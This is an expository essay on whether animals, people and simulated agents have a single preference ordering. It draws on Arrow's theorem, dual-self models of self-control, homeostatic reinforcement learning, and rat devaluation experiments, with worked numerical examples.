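- No single motive always gets its way whatever the others favour.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in a 1986 chapter, *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. Faust complains of having two souls. Two motives are enough for the theorem, so it could apply to an agent with one drive and one learned preference.

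Majority rule fails differently with two motives. Suppose only hunger and safety matter, and the animal treats two places as equal whenever these motives disagree. It then ranks the field and the hedge as equal. It also ranks the hedge as equal to a poorer field with 4 units of food and 2 of safety. In a transitive ordering, the two fields would then have to be equal to each other, but both motives favour the first field over the poorer one.

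According to Vienneau, Krause later called an agent's method of choosing from its rankings its "character", and let the rankings change with experience. Two animals with the same hunger, thirst and fear could therefore have different characters, if one followed the majority of its rankings and the other always put safety first.

Gregory Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) describes a common assumption that a person's choices accurately reflect their underlying values. If those choices are consistent enough, we can describe them as maximising expected utility. But Arrow's theorem implies that each of an agent's motives may be perfectly consistent while the agent's choices are still too inconsistent for a utility function.

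### Which condition could a mind break?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics hold that we can't reasonably require a method of social choice to meet all of Arrow's conditions. The same could be true of a mind, though some conditions are harder to give up than others.

Fishburn would give up transitivity because he thinks reasonable people sometimes have circular preferences that reflect their true feelings. This is easier to accept when people compare marriage partners on a questionnaire than when an animal has to settle on one option in order to eat.

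Letting one motive always decide is less objectionable in a mind than letting one person always decide is in a state, because ignoring a motive such as thirst does not treat anyone unfairly. The difficulty is practical, since an animal that always puts safety first may starve because it won't leave cover to feed.

An agent could also let other options affect how it ranks two places. Suppose a place gets one point from each motive for every other place it beats on that motive. With only the field and the riverbank to compare, the field wins by 2 points to 1. Now add two puddles that are better than the field for thirst but worse than the riverbank for every motive. The riverbank then wins, with 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 points to the field's 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. A mind might work this way, but the puddles are a poor reason to change the decision.

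The requirement to handle every combination of rankings is easier to drop, because an animal's motives may conflict only in certain ways. Suppose the animal has to decide how far from its burrow to forage. If each of its three motives has a best distance, and other distances get steadily worse on either side, majority rule can't produce a circle. But majority rule does produce one for the field, the riverbank and the hedge, so an animal that faces choices like that needs another solution.

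The remaining condition is that the agent should follow its motives when they all agree. An animal that breaks this condition gives up food, water and safety and gains nothing in return. Habit might lead an animal to do this, but it is hard to see how doing so could be reasonable.

### The case against treating motives as voters

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but hunger also varies in strength. A starving animal and a slightly hungry one both rank the field first for food. If their rankings for thirst and safety also match, any method that uses only rankings must give both animals the same result. That is a serious defect in a model of motivation, because most of hunger's effect depends on its strength.

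The number of motives is also arbitrary. Suppose we split hunger into an appetite for protein and an appetite for carbohydrate, both of which rank the places as hunger did. The hedge now ties with the field instead of beating it, and the circle disappears, even though we have only changed how we count the animal's motives. This problem doesn't arise with voters because it is usually clear how many people there are.

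These objections show only that Arrow's theorem can't prove a mind lacks a single ordering, because the theorem assumes that the strength of each motive plays no part. A mind could still lack one for other reasons.

### Adding up the strength of motives

The sum that gave values to the waterhole and the fruit bush in the earlier example does use the strength of each motive. With safety added, it becomes:

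V(place) = w₁ × food + w₂ × water + w₃ × safety

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the current strengths of hunger, thirst and fear. With the amounts from the table above, three different bodily states give these values:

| State | Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Field | Riverbank | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | 3, 1, 1 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| hungry and thirsty | 2, 2, 1 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| frightened | 1, 1, 3 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

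Each row is a complete and transitive ordering, because each place gets one number and ranking by number can't produce a cycle. For the hungry and thirsty animal, the sum ranks the places riverbank, field, hedge, a compromise that doesn't match the ranking of any one motive.

But the animal's ordering changes with its state. Suppose an observer sees the animal choose the field over the riverbank when hungry, the riverbank over the hedge when hungry and thirsty, and the hedge over the field when frightened. These choices form the same cycle as majority rule, even though the animal had a transitive ordering in each state. To show that an animal has no ordering, an experimenter would have to keep its bodily state constant across all three comparisons. A single state-dependent utility function u(o, s), where o is the option and s is the state, can represent all these choices.

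The sum only makes sense if food, water and safety have values in the same units. Arrow raised this difficulty about adding up different people's welfare. *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) quotes him as saying in 1987, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Adding up motives within one animal is easier to defend, since one brain has to make the choice. The rats that combined sucrose with brain stimulation provide some evidence that brains do add up different rewards.

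A simple sum may still be wrong in detail. It gives each unit of food the same value regardless of how much water comes with it, but thirsty rats eat less dry food. It also lets a large enough meal make up for any danger. A more complicated formula could fix both problems, and it would still produce an ordering as long as it gave each place a single number.

Balleine's sated rats are a harder case, because they behaved as if they used an old weight for hunger at the lever and a new one at the food magazine. We can't predict from the formula which weight a rat will use for its next action.

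### A game between two selves

Another approach is to give the parts of a person different aims and work out what happens when they interact. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Each short-run self exists for one period and cares only about its own pleasure, while the long-run self cares about the pleasure of all of them.

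In each period, the long-run self can first change what the current short-run self wants, though doing so reduces the pleasure of both. The short-run self then chooses whatever it now wants most. The long-run self can't fix its policy in advance, so it faces the same decision about self-control in the next period.

Since the long-run self can predict how the short-run self will respond, the game reduces to one maximisation problem. In the version that Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, use for spending, the person maximises

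Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(cₜ) − g(ūₜ − u(cₜ))]

Here u(cₜ) is the pleasure of what the person consumes in period t, and ūₜ is the most pleasure they could have had in that period. The function g gives the burden of self-control, which depends on how much immediate pleasure the person gives up. The number δ, between 0 and 1, makes later periods count for less.

Suppose a person can have fruit, which gives 6 units of pleasure now and has no later effects, or cake, which gives 10 now and takes away 6 later. The fruit is worth 6 overall and the cake 4. To choose the fruit, the person must give up 4 units of immediate pleasure, which takes self-control. If self-control subtracts a quarter of a unit for each unit given up, the fruit is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the person chooses it. If it subtracts three quarters of a unit, the fruit is worth only 6 − 3 = 3, and the person eats the cake.

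Both people would be better off with no cake in the house, because the fruit would then be worth the full 6. The first person would sacrifice up to 1 unit to have the cake taken away, even though they would have resisted it anyway. The model can explain why people pay to lose an option, as some addicted people do when they enter a locked clinic. The long-run self in this model can always resist by accepting some loss, but it can't in the hot mode of Bernheim and Rangel's addiction model.

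### When the game gives a single ordering

With a constant cost per unit, which we can call γ, the game leads to a weighted sum. The value of an option is

total value − γ × (greatest immediate pleasure on offer − immediate pleasure of this option)

The greatest immediate pleasure available is the same whichever option the person chooses, so it doesn't affect how the options rank. The person chooses the option for which total value plus γ times immediate pleasure is highest, so the choices follow a single ordering even though the model has two players.

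That changes if self-control gets harder the more of it a person uses. Suppose the cost is x²/16, where x is the immediate pleasure given up. With only fruit and cake on offer, the fruit is worth 6 − 16/16 = 5 and the cake 4, so the person chooses the fruit. Now add an ice cream sundae that gives 14 units of pleasure now and costs 14 later:

| Option | Total value | Pleasure given up | Cost of self-control | Net value |
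|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| cake | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| sundae | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person now chooses the cake, although they choose the fruit over the cake when there is no sundae, so no single ordering of the three desserts fits their choices. Unlike the puddles, the sundae is a good reason to change the decision, because it makes the fruit harder to choose. The person is still maximising one quantity, but its value for each dessert depends on the whole menu.

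Fudenberg and Levine favour a model in which self-control gets harder the more of it a person uses, partly because people show less self-control when distracted. In two experiments they cite, for example, distracted people ate more desserts. If mental effort and self-control draw on the same limited resource, a distracted person has already used some of it, so further self-control is harder.

The model also predicts that the immediacy effect should reverse fewer choices when the rewards are uncertain. In the model, a 50 per cent chance of a treat is half as tempting as the treat itself but less than half as hard to resist, because self-control gets disproportionately harder as temptation grows. Data that Keren and Roelofsma published in 1995 fit this prediction. Fudenberg and Levine report that they learned of the data only after writing their first paper on the model, so the fit is better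 evidence than if they had already known the data, though other theories also explain the result.

Fudenberg and Levine also apply the model to money, supposing that people limit temptation by deciding in advance how much cash to carry. The model then predicts that people will spend all of a small cash windfall but save most of a small windfall paid into a bank account. It also predicts that they will be more cautious about small bets than large ones. In one example, a person with $300 in cash and $300,000 in wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, because the loss would take a third of the evening's spending money. The same person accepts an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, because that bet affects their savings.

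### Problems with the two selves

The predictions depend on how long a short-run self lasts, which the original model treats as fixed. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) acknowledge in *Timing and Self-Control* that this assumption has implausible results. A commitment can be very valuable if made one period before a temptation but has no value if made in the same period, whether a period is a day or a minute. In their revised model, the short-run selves also care about the future, but less than the long-run self does. Self-control uses up a mental resource that takes time to recover, so two temptations in quick succession are about as hard to resist as two at once.

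The original model can explain why many people in the Amsterdam snack experiment switched from fruit when the day came, since next week's chocolate doesn't tempt today's short-run self. It doesn't explain why present hunger affected orders for next week, because the present short-run self had nothing to gain from those orders. Projection bias explains that effect better.

The two selves also agree about how good each food is at the moment and disagree only about how much the future matters. That makes them a poor model of Dickinson's melon or the full rat at the lever, because neither case need involve a conflict between present pleasure and later harm. To model these cases, the two selves would have to assign different values to the same food at the same time.

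## Simulated agents whose preferences are computed from their needs

In a simulation, the modeller writes the agent's needs into the program, so we can compare them at every step with what the agent has learned to prefer. An experimenter studying a rat has to infer both its hunger and its preferences from the rat's behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, designed such agents using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the value it stores for each one to collect as much reward as possible. The designer usually decides how much reward each outcome brings, but Keramati and Gutkin calculated it from the agent's bodily needs.

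### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body by a list H of quantities such as blood sugar and temperature. Each has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the level that is best for the body. The drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

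r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Hull had also treated a fall in drive as a reward, but his theory could not explain why money, or a light that signals food, is rewarding even though neither reduces a drive directly. Keramati and Gutkin's agents can learn to value something like this because it leads to a fall in drive later.

The numbers n and m set the shape of the drive, and Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. Take an animal with two needs, food and water, and let n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square root of (food deficit⁴ + water deficit⁴). A meal that supplies 2 units of food and no water has these values:

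| State before the meal | Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very hungry | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| very hungry and very thirsty | 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| slightly hungry | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Thirst halves the value of the meal to a very hungry animal, even though the meal does not affect thirst. A salty meal that also adds 1 to the water deficit can be bad even for a hungry animal. If the animal has a food deficit of 2 and a water deficit of 4, this meal raises the drive from 16.5 to 25, so it is worth −8.5.

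Earlier need-based models of choice, such as the one that Busemeyer, Townsend and Stout published in 2002, multiply the size of an outcome by the strength of the need. Keramati and Gutkin show that this approximates their own formula for small outcomes. For the very hungry animal in the example, each unit of food would be worth 8, and the two approaches separate as the meal gets larger:

| Units of food | Need × amount | Fall in drive |
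|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 12 |
| 8 | 64 | 0 |

The last column also makes the agent cautious. It prefers a certain meal of 2 units, which is worth 12, to a gamble worth 8 that gives an even chance of 4 units or nothing.

### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can over time. Suppose the drive starts at 16 and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. One path takes the drive to 4 and then to 0, and another takes it to 25 and then to 0. The first brings a total reward of 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 and the second −9 + 0.9 × 25 = 13.5. If we add up the drive along each path with the same discounting, the totals are 4 and 25. In general,

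total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Whatever raises one total lowers the other.

The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is below 1. Without discounting, both paths bring a total reward of 16, so the agent would not favor the one that stays closer to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. The proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point, since a path that ends elsewhere adds another term to the equation. It further assumes that the agent correctly estimates how each outcome affects its body.

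The result follows almost directly from defining reward as a change in drive, so it is not evidence that animals work this way. But it implies that if an agent of this kind has a preference that works against its bodily needs in the long run, that preference must come from a gap or an error in what the agent has learned.

Even this agent can act against its drive for a while. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell less each day, and when the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response. Unlike a thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature, they warmed themselves when they were not cold, because doing so made the later fall smaller.

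### A value stored from another bodily state

Suppose the animal in the first table learned to press a lever for the meal when it was very hungry, and stored the value 12. If it still uses that number when full, it will work for a meal that is now worth −4. Rigoli gives a standard rule for correcting a stored value V after a reward r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

With α = 0.5 and every meal worth −4, the stored value falls from 12 to 4, then to 0, then to −2. The animal needs three bad meals to learn that it should stop. When it is very hungry again, its stored value is too low, at −2 for a meal that is worth 12.

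To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to track its bodily state and predict how the meal will change it. It can then calculate that 2 more units of food would take it past the set point, even if it has never eaten when full. Keramati and Gutkin describe an agent that learns which outcome follows each action, uses the outcome's taste to estimate its effect on the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate and the body's current state.

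This agent looks after itself better than a rat does. Balleine's full rats kept pressing for pellets until they had eaten them while full, and Lopez and colleagues found that tasting a drink without thirst had no detectable effect once the rats were thirsty again. We can work out how agents that store different things would behave in the same tests:

| What the agent stores | Newly full: presses as before? | After eating the food while full, away from the lever: presses less? | Hungry again: presses as before? |
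|---|---|---|---|
| one value for pressing | yes | no | yes |
| a value for pressing in each bodily state | no | no | yes |
| the food's effect on the body | no | already presses less | yes |
| the food's value in each state in which it has eaten it | yes, if it falls back on the old value | yes | yes |
| (rats) | yes | yes | yes |

Only the fourth agent matches the rats. It has to store what the lever brings separately from what the food is worth, so that eating the food elsewhere can change how much it presses. The second agent fails because it can learn about pressing while full only by trying it. A program that estimates values for unfamiliar states from similar ones might keep pressing, but eating away from the lever would still teach it nothing about pressing.

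Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) write in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that most studies have used agents that learn what to do in each combination of bodily state and surroundings without a model of either. They also suggest an intermediate agent that has a model of its own body but not of where food is. People are a little like this, since we can predict when we will be hungry.

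### What the simulations get right about animals

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents reproduce some experimental results that Hull's theory could not. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that brought water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. When water came by both routes, however, the animals stopped at the same total amount. The agents did the same, because they calculated reward from the water they could taste, while their thirst depended on all the water they received. This way of calculating reward can also mislead the agents, because they find a sweetener with no calories rewarding if its taste leads them to expect energy.

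The same mechanism could explain why rats experiencing a salt appetite for the first time immediately approached a signal for salt. If an agent has an inborn estimate that saltiness means sodium, a sodium shortage immediately makes anything that predicts saltiness more valuable. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, on the principle that a nutrient's reward value should depend on appetite. But an agent that calculated all its values this way would also immediately prefer an action that had earned salt, and the rats in the 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas did not.

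Dayan built the difference between signals and actions into his model. The model starts from a 1995 experiment in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions to earn a pellet. When the rats were full, they immediately did less of the second action, but they did less of the first only if they had already eaten pellets while full.

The model has an inborn route that responds to the body's present state and a second route that learns how much better each action is than the agent's average result in that situation, partly by recording what the action leads to. In Dayan's simulation, tasting the food in a new state changes the agent's choice of action only between about the 25th and 75th rounds of training. Before then, the agent has not learned enough about the outcome. Afterward, it always chooses the same action, so that action is no better than its average result, and the choice has become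 a habit.

Dayan's model matches the rats' behavior more closely than Keramati and Gutkin's because he designed it around these findings, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. He also drops the assumption that every preference follows from the present drive. A later paper, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's condition, which is a different way to correct a value learned in another state.

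### Robots with a need and a source of pleasure

In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot whose need and pleasure can favour different places. They based the simulation on Hull's theory and took inspiration from Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking". The robot moved around a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four recharging stations. Its battery held up to 50 units of energy, the set point was 30, and the robot died if the battery ran out. Different robots used 0.1, 1 or 3 units per step.

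| Station | Charge per step, equal stations | Charge per step, unequal stations | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Half the robots had only the need for energy. They scored 1 at the set point, minus 1 for each unit below it or half a point for each unit above it. So they were rewarded for being near the set point, rather than for getting closer to it as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. For the other robots, Berto and colleagues added to this score the pleasure of whichever station the robot was using. Each station's pleasure never changed, so the robots had to learn where the pleasure was but could not come to like a station more or less.

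After 25,000 rounds of training for each of the 12 combinations, the robots favoured these stations:

| Energy used per step | Equal stations, need only | Equal stations, with pleasure | Unequal stations, need only | Unequal stations, with pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | stayed near A and C | C | A | A and C |
| 1 | any, close by or inside | C, then A, then B | D and B | B and C |
| 3 | the nearest | the nearest | B | B |

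Pleasure changed where the two types of robot with lower energy consumption went, but not the type with the highest. Berto and colleagues conclude that a robot ignores pleasure when its survival is at risk. But when the stations were equal, the robots with the highest consumption had little choice. Their batteries lasted ten steps from the set point, and a station could at most replace the charge they used, so they could not store extra charge for a trip to a more pleasant station.

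The result for the most economical robot is also doubtful. When the stations were equal, it spent most of its time in station C, and Berto and colleagues say it preferred pleasure to meeting its need. But its total reward, which included the pleasure, fell during training. A robot that sat in station C with a full battery would score −10 + 4 = −6 at each step, while one that waited outside near the set point would score 1. The robot seems to have stayed in station C because it learned badly, not because the pleasure outweighed its need.

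One reason may be that the robot could not tell whether its battery was above or below the set point. Berto and colleagues list the size of the gap between battery and set point among the robot's inputs, but not its direction. A battery at 20 therefore gave the robot the same reading as one at 40, although recharging helps in the first case and hurts in the second. With unequal stations, the same type of robot did better, and it stayed nearer the set point with pleasure than without it. Station A is fairly pleasant and charges slowly, so need and pleasure both favoured it.

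Newer agents have richer bodies and surroundings, but they all still start from drives that someone has specified. Yoshida and colleagues describe some that learn from camera images, and a physical robot that learned to regulate its own internal state. In a 2023 study by Dulberg and colleagues, several sub-agents each learned to satisfy one need and competed to choose the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report that this arrangement worked better in complex environments. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some agents can also observe a partner's bodily state.

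### Who chooses the set points?

Berto and colleagues chose the set point of 30 and note that it can be changed. Nothing in the robot's world makes 30 better than 50, since the robot can die only from an empty battery. If the set point is arbitrary, so are the preferences that follow from it. The robot's discomfort at a full battery, for example, exists only because its designers added a penalty for it.

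*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that such settings are not arbitrary, because the agent's survival and functioning depend on them. This is a good argument for an animal's temperature, because the range that allows survival is narrow and measurable. Keramati and Gutkin similarly treat the set points and the numbers n and m as products of evolution. They suggest reading the drive as a measure of how rare a given state is among healthy members of the species. But this requires data about the animal, and most simulations use round numbers instead.

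An agent's preferences also depend on the shape of its drive, even when the set points are the same. Keramati and Gutkin's drive grows in the same way on both sides of the set point, so an agent with too much food will work to get back down to it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) objects that a full agent would not try to return to the edge of hunger, and proposes counting only deficits. It treats both versions as expected utility maximisation, but the two utility functions would give an agent with a surplus different preferences.

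A modeller who includes several needs also has to decide how to compare them. Suppose the animal in the first example has a food deficit of 4 and a water deficit of 3. A meal that supplies 2 units of food is worth 8.5, and a drink that supplies 2 units of water is worth 2.3. If we measure water in units half the size, the water deficit becomes 6 and the drink supplies 4 units. The meal is then worth 3.2 and the drink 22.9, so the animal's preference reverses even though its body has not changed. The theory therefore derives preferences from drives only after someone has decided how much water matters as much as a unit of food, and that decision is already a large part of a preference between them.

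Choices alone may not reveal which drives an agent has. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. They show that, when the drive is the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as making the agent feel that much hungrier than it is. In the example, a bonus of 8 makes the meal worth −4 + 8 = 4 to a full animal, the same as it is worth without the bonus to an animal with a deficit of 2. An observer who sees the full animal eat can't tell whether it likes the taste, has a higher set point or misjudges its own hunger. Offering plain food would help, because an animal with a higher set point would overeat that too.

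### Rewards learned from signals and from other people

People also want many things that meet no bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover rewards such as company or novelty, which have no known regulatory system. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that a person's financial goals could act as set points. But if any goal can be a set point, we can describe every learned preference as a drive, and deriving preferences from drives no longer explains anything.

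Rigoli reviews how people and animals acquire new ends, as opposed to new means to old ends. One way is conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal that has accompanied a reward becomes rewarding itself. Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual signal before giving them sugar solution, then paired the sugar with illness. Even then, the rats pressed a lever that produced only the signal. Rigoli concludes that they valued the signal for itself. They had not pressed this lever before the sugar was paired with illness, so an old habit cannot explain why they pressed it.

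The conclusion also requires that the rats had discovered their aversion to the sucrose, which in Balleine and Dickinson's 1991 experiment happened only after they tasted it again. Otherwise, they might have pressed for the signal because they still wanted the sucrose. Letting them taste it again before the test would rule this out.

Rigoli also cites an experiment by Rescorla in which one signal predicted food and a second signal predicted the first. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the first signal but still responded to the second. A signal can therefore keep its value after the need behind it is gone, especially when the signal is a step further from the food. The experiment measured only Pavlovian responses, though, and Rigoli notes that no one has tested whether animals would also work for the second signal.

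Rigoli thinks such acquired rewards evolved because working out how every action serves a bodily need would take too much calculation. Someone who values money for its own sake can ignore most of what it will eventually buy, but may keep pursuing it when it no longer brings anything they need. Acquired rewards do fade if no other reward ever follows them, although a response that has faded in one place can return in another.

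The other way is to learn from people. Parents who reward exam success with cake may lead a child to value success for itself, which is conditioned reinforcement again. Rigoli also describes imitative incentive learning, in which someone adopts a goal they see another person pursue. A child could come to want a toy because another child wants it, without first getting food, comfort or any other reward from it. A need for company or approval might explain why the child imitates others, but the choice of toy would depend on whom the child watched.

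## Which description should a model of the agent use?

The designer of a simulated agent can decide what the agent needs and how its preferences depend on those needs. With a rat or a person, we have to infer the preferences from behaviour. One possible method, from decision theory, is to look for probabilities and utilities that would make the agent's actions maximise expected utility. Butterfill argues that this method fails if some of the actions come from processes that don't maximise expected utility.

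### Butterfill's argument

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to use decision theory to elucidate subjective probability and desirability, or roughly what it is to believe something to some degree and to prefer one thing to another. In *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, Butterfill argues that this aim conflicts with the evidence that habits and goal-directed processes both control action. In outline:

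1. Decision theory elucidates subjective probability and preference.
2. These same probabilities and preferences guide the goal-directed process, which maximises expected utility.
3. Habit dominates some of the actions that agents have learned to perform for an outcome.
4. Habit and the goal-directed process can favour opposite actions.
5. So some actions do not maximise expected utility.
6. So decision theory does not elucidate subjective probability and preference.

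The last step depends on how we use the theory to find an agent's preferences. If we assume that every action maximises expected utility, we can mistake a habit for a preference. For example, a rat that presses a lever out of habit, even after learning that the pellets it delivers are disgusting, would count as preferring the pellets.

Butterfill thinks researchers need an "anchor" to ensure they mean the same thing by "preference". Suppose one researcher says a full rat still wants pellets and another says it doesn't. If one is judging by the rat's behaviour at the lever and the other by its behaviour at the food magazine, they may both be right about different states of the rat, and without an anchor they can't tell whether they disagree.

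Premise 2 is stronger than the evidence for it. Devaluation experiments show that rats perform an action less often when its outcome loses value, but a rat could do this without maximising anything. This doesn't support Jeffrey's theory, though, because if goal-directed actions don't maximise expected utility either, even fewer actions fit it. The step to 5 also requires that habit at least sometimes determines what the rat does when the two processes would produce different actions. The pressing that continued after devaluation in the early experiments suggests that it does.

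The argument applies to drives as well as habits. If fullness acts directly on a rat's response at the food magazine, that response may not reflect the preference that guides its lever pressing.

Butterfill thinks the argument counts only against using decision theory to explain what preferences are. An economist can still use the theory to predict what people will buy, and a philosopher can use it to describe how an ideally rational agent would act, since real agents' habits are not evidence about the ideal agent. But both uses need a source of utilities. A forecaster who infers the value of pellets from lever pressing will make bad predictions about visits to the magazine, and an adviser has to decide whether to base utilities on a person's learned preferences or on their drives.

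### Modelling only preferences or only drives

One response is to apply decision theory only to goal-directed action. The utilities then represent learned preferences, and habits and Pavlovian responses no longer count as evidence about them. We can still explain what preferences are by describing their role in goal-directed action. The model also fits the results of the lever experiments in which rats' hunger changed.

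We can't tell whether a rat's lever press is goal-directed just by watching it. Before inferring a preference from the press, we would have to check whether the rat's pressing changes when we devalue the food and when we change the relation between pressing and food. If we instead counted an action as goal-directed whenever it maximises expected utility, no goal-directed action could count against the theory that such actions maximise expected utility. Even with these tests, the model leaves out whether the rat will collect the pellet it has earned.

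A model based only on drives has a different advantage. An experimenter can control hunger by controlling when the rat eats, so we don't have to infer it from the choices we want to explain. The model correctly predicts that a rat will visit the food magazine less once it is full, but it wrongly predicts that the rat will also immediately press the lever less. We could correct this by adding a memory of what each food was worth in each state and letting that memory control lever pressing, but the memory would be a learned preference, so the model would no longer be based only on drives.

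### A single ordering for the lever and the magazine

With a system-level ordering, we would not need to sort actions by their causes. One utility function would cover everything the agent does, and we could use it in theories of markets, games and policy. Balleine's full rats are a good test of this approach because they pressed the lever as often as hungry rats but opened the magazine less.

Suppose each press takes the rat 1 unit of effort and brings a pellet one time in ten. If the rat presses, a pellet must be worth more than 10 units to it, because getting one takes ten presses on average. Opening the magazine also takes 1 unit. If the rat hears a pellet drop and doesn't open the magazine, the pellet must be worth less than 1 unit. No single value for the pellet fits both behaviors.

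| Value of a pellet | Presses the lever? | Opens the magazine? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes |
| 12 | yes | yes |
| (full rat) | yes | no |

A compromise value of 5 is the worst choice, because it gives the wrong answer for both actions.

These figures exaggerate the conflict. The real rats opened the magazine less often but did not stop, and no pellets arrived during the test. A single value still can't explain why fullness reduced one action and not the other. Lever pressing is sensitive enough to show the change, because it did fall in full rats that had already eaten the pellets while full.

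### Describing the options more finely

Thoma gives an example of a similar conflict that is easy to resolve. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available each day. She isn't indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if the drink she chose had been slightly harder to get. No ordering of coffee and tea fits these choices. But she had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm, so we can say that she prefers coffee on an ordinary day and tea before a meeting. According to Thoma, decision theorists usually have to describe options in this much detail, because otherwise they would keep finding inconsistent choices.

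We could do the same for the rat by giving a pellet a value of 12 when the rat is at the lever and 0.5 when it is at the magazine. But the meeting changes what Thoma gets out of drinking coffee, while the rat at the lever is working for the same pellet that it will later leave in the magazine. If the rat could foresee this, it would have no reason to press. So the finer description restores an ordering only if a pellet's value depends on where the rat is when it decides, as well as on what it gets.

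If we can add a new distinction whenever two choices conflict, no choices could count against the model. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses an example of such a conflict from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ordering of the apples fits both choices, but we could say that the guest has preferences about apples in particular contexts, follows a rule of politeness, or wants the host's approval.

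Dietrich and List point out that such explanations can fit the same choices but lead to different predictions in new situations. For example, if the host left the room, a guest who only wanted approval might take the large apple, while one who strictly followed a rule would not.

A finer description is testable if we choose its distinctions in advance. If we distinguish pellets by how many actions the rat must perform to reach them, we would expect pressing to follow hunger directly when there is no flap between the lever and the food, and experimenters have found that it does. But this distinction comes from research into how the rat's responses work, and the main attraction of a single ordering was that we wouldn't need such research.

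### Explaining the difference by beliefs

Perhaps the rat values pellets equally in both places but has different beliefs in each. In *Preferences*, Guala describes two men who both go to the restaurant Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. We can't infer their preferences from their choices unless we also know what they believe.

The full rat might likewise value a pellet at 12 but leave the magazine closed because it doubts there is one inside. With the illustrative numbers, it would have to put the chance of a pellet below 1 in 12. Some doubt was reasonable in Balleine's test, because no pellets arrived. But the hungry rats had the same evidence and opened the magazine more. So a defender of this account has to explain why being full would make a rat doubt that a pellet had arrived without also making it doubt that pressing brings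 pellets.

We can also fit almost any choice if we are free to choose the beliefs. Suppose the effort of a press offsets 1 unit of value. The press is worthwhile if a pellet is worth 12 units and has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but also if it is worth 2 units and has a 60 per cent chance, because the expected value is 1.2 either way. To test the explanation, we need separate evidence about what the rat believes. An experimenter could place a pellet behind a transparent flap. If the full rats had stayed away because they doubted a pellet was there, they should now open the magazine as readily as the hungry rats, whereas the difference should remain if fullness acts directly on the response.

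### Treating the ordering as a summary

A defender of a single preference ordering could accept that several processes control behaviour and still attribute that ordering to the whole agent. Butterfill describes such a reply, which uses David Marr's distinction, from his 1982 book *Vision*, between what a system is for and the detailed steps by which it works. On this reply, the agent as a whole maximises expected utility, and habits and goal-directed processes are how it does so.

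For some habits, it is plausible to describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Suppose that thinking about a choice lowers utility by 1 unit, while acting from habit leads to a mistake one time in twenty, and each mistake lowers utility by 10. Habit then loses only 0.5 units on average, so relying on it is the better policy, even though some of the resulting actions don't maximise expected utility. To find the agent's preferences, we would have to observe it on many occasions, because any single action might be a mistake. The description can also become wrong after an intervention. If an experimenter permanently devalues the food, the same habit loses 10 units every time.

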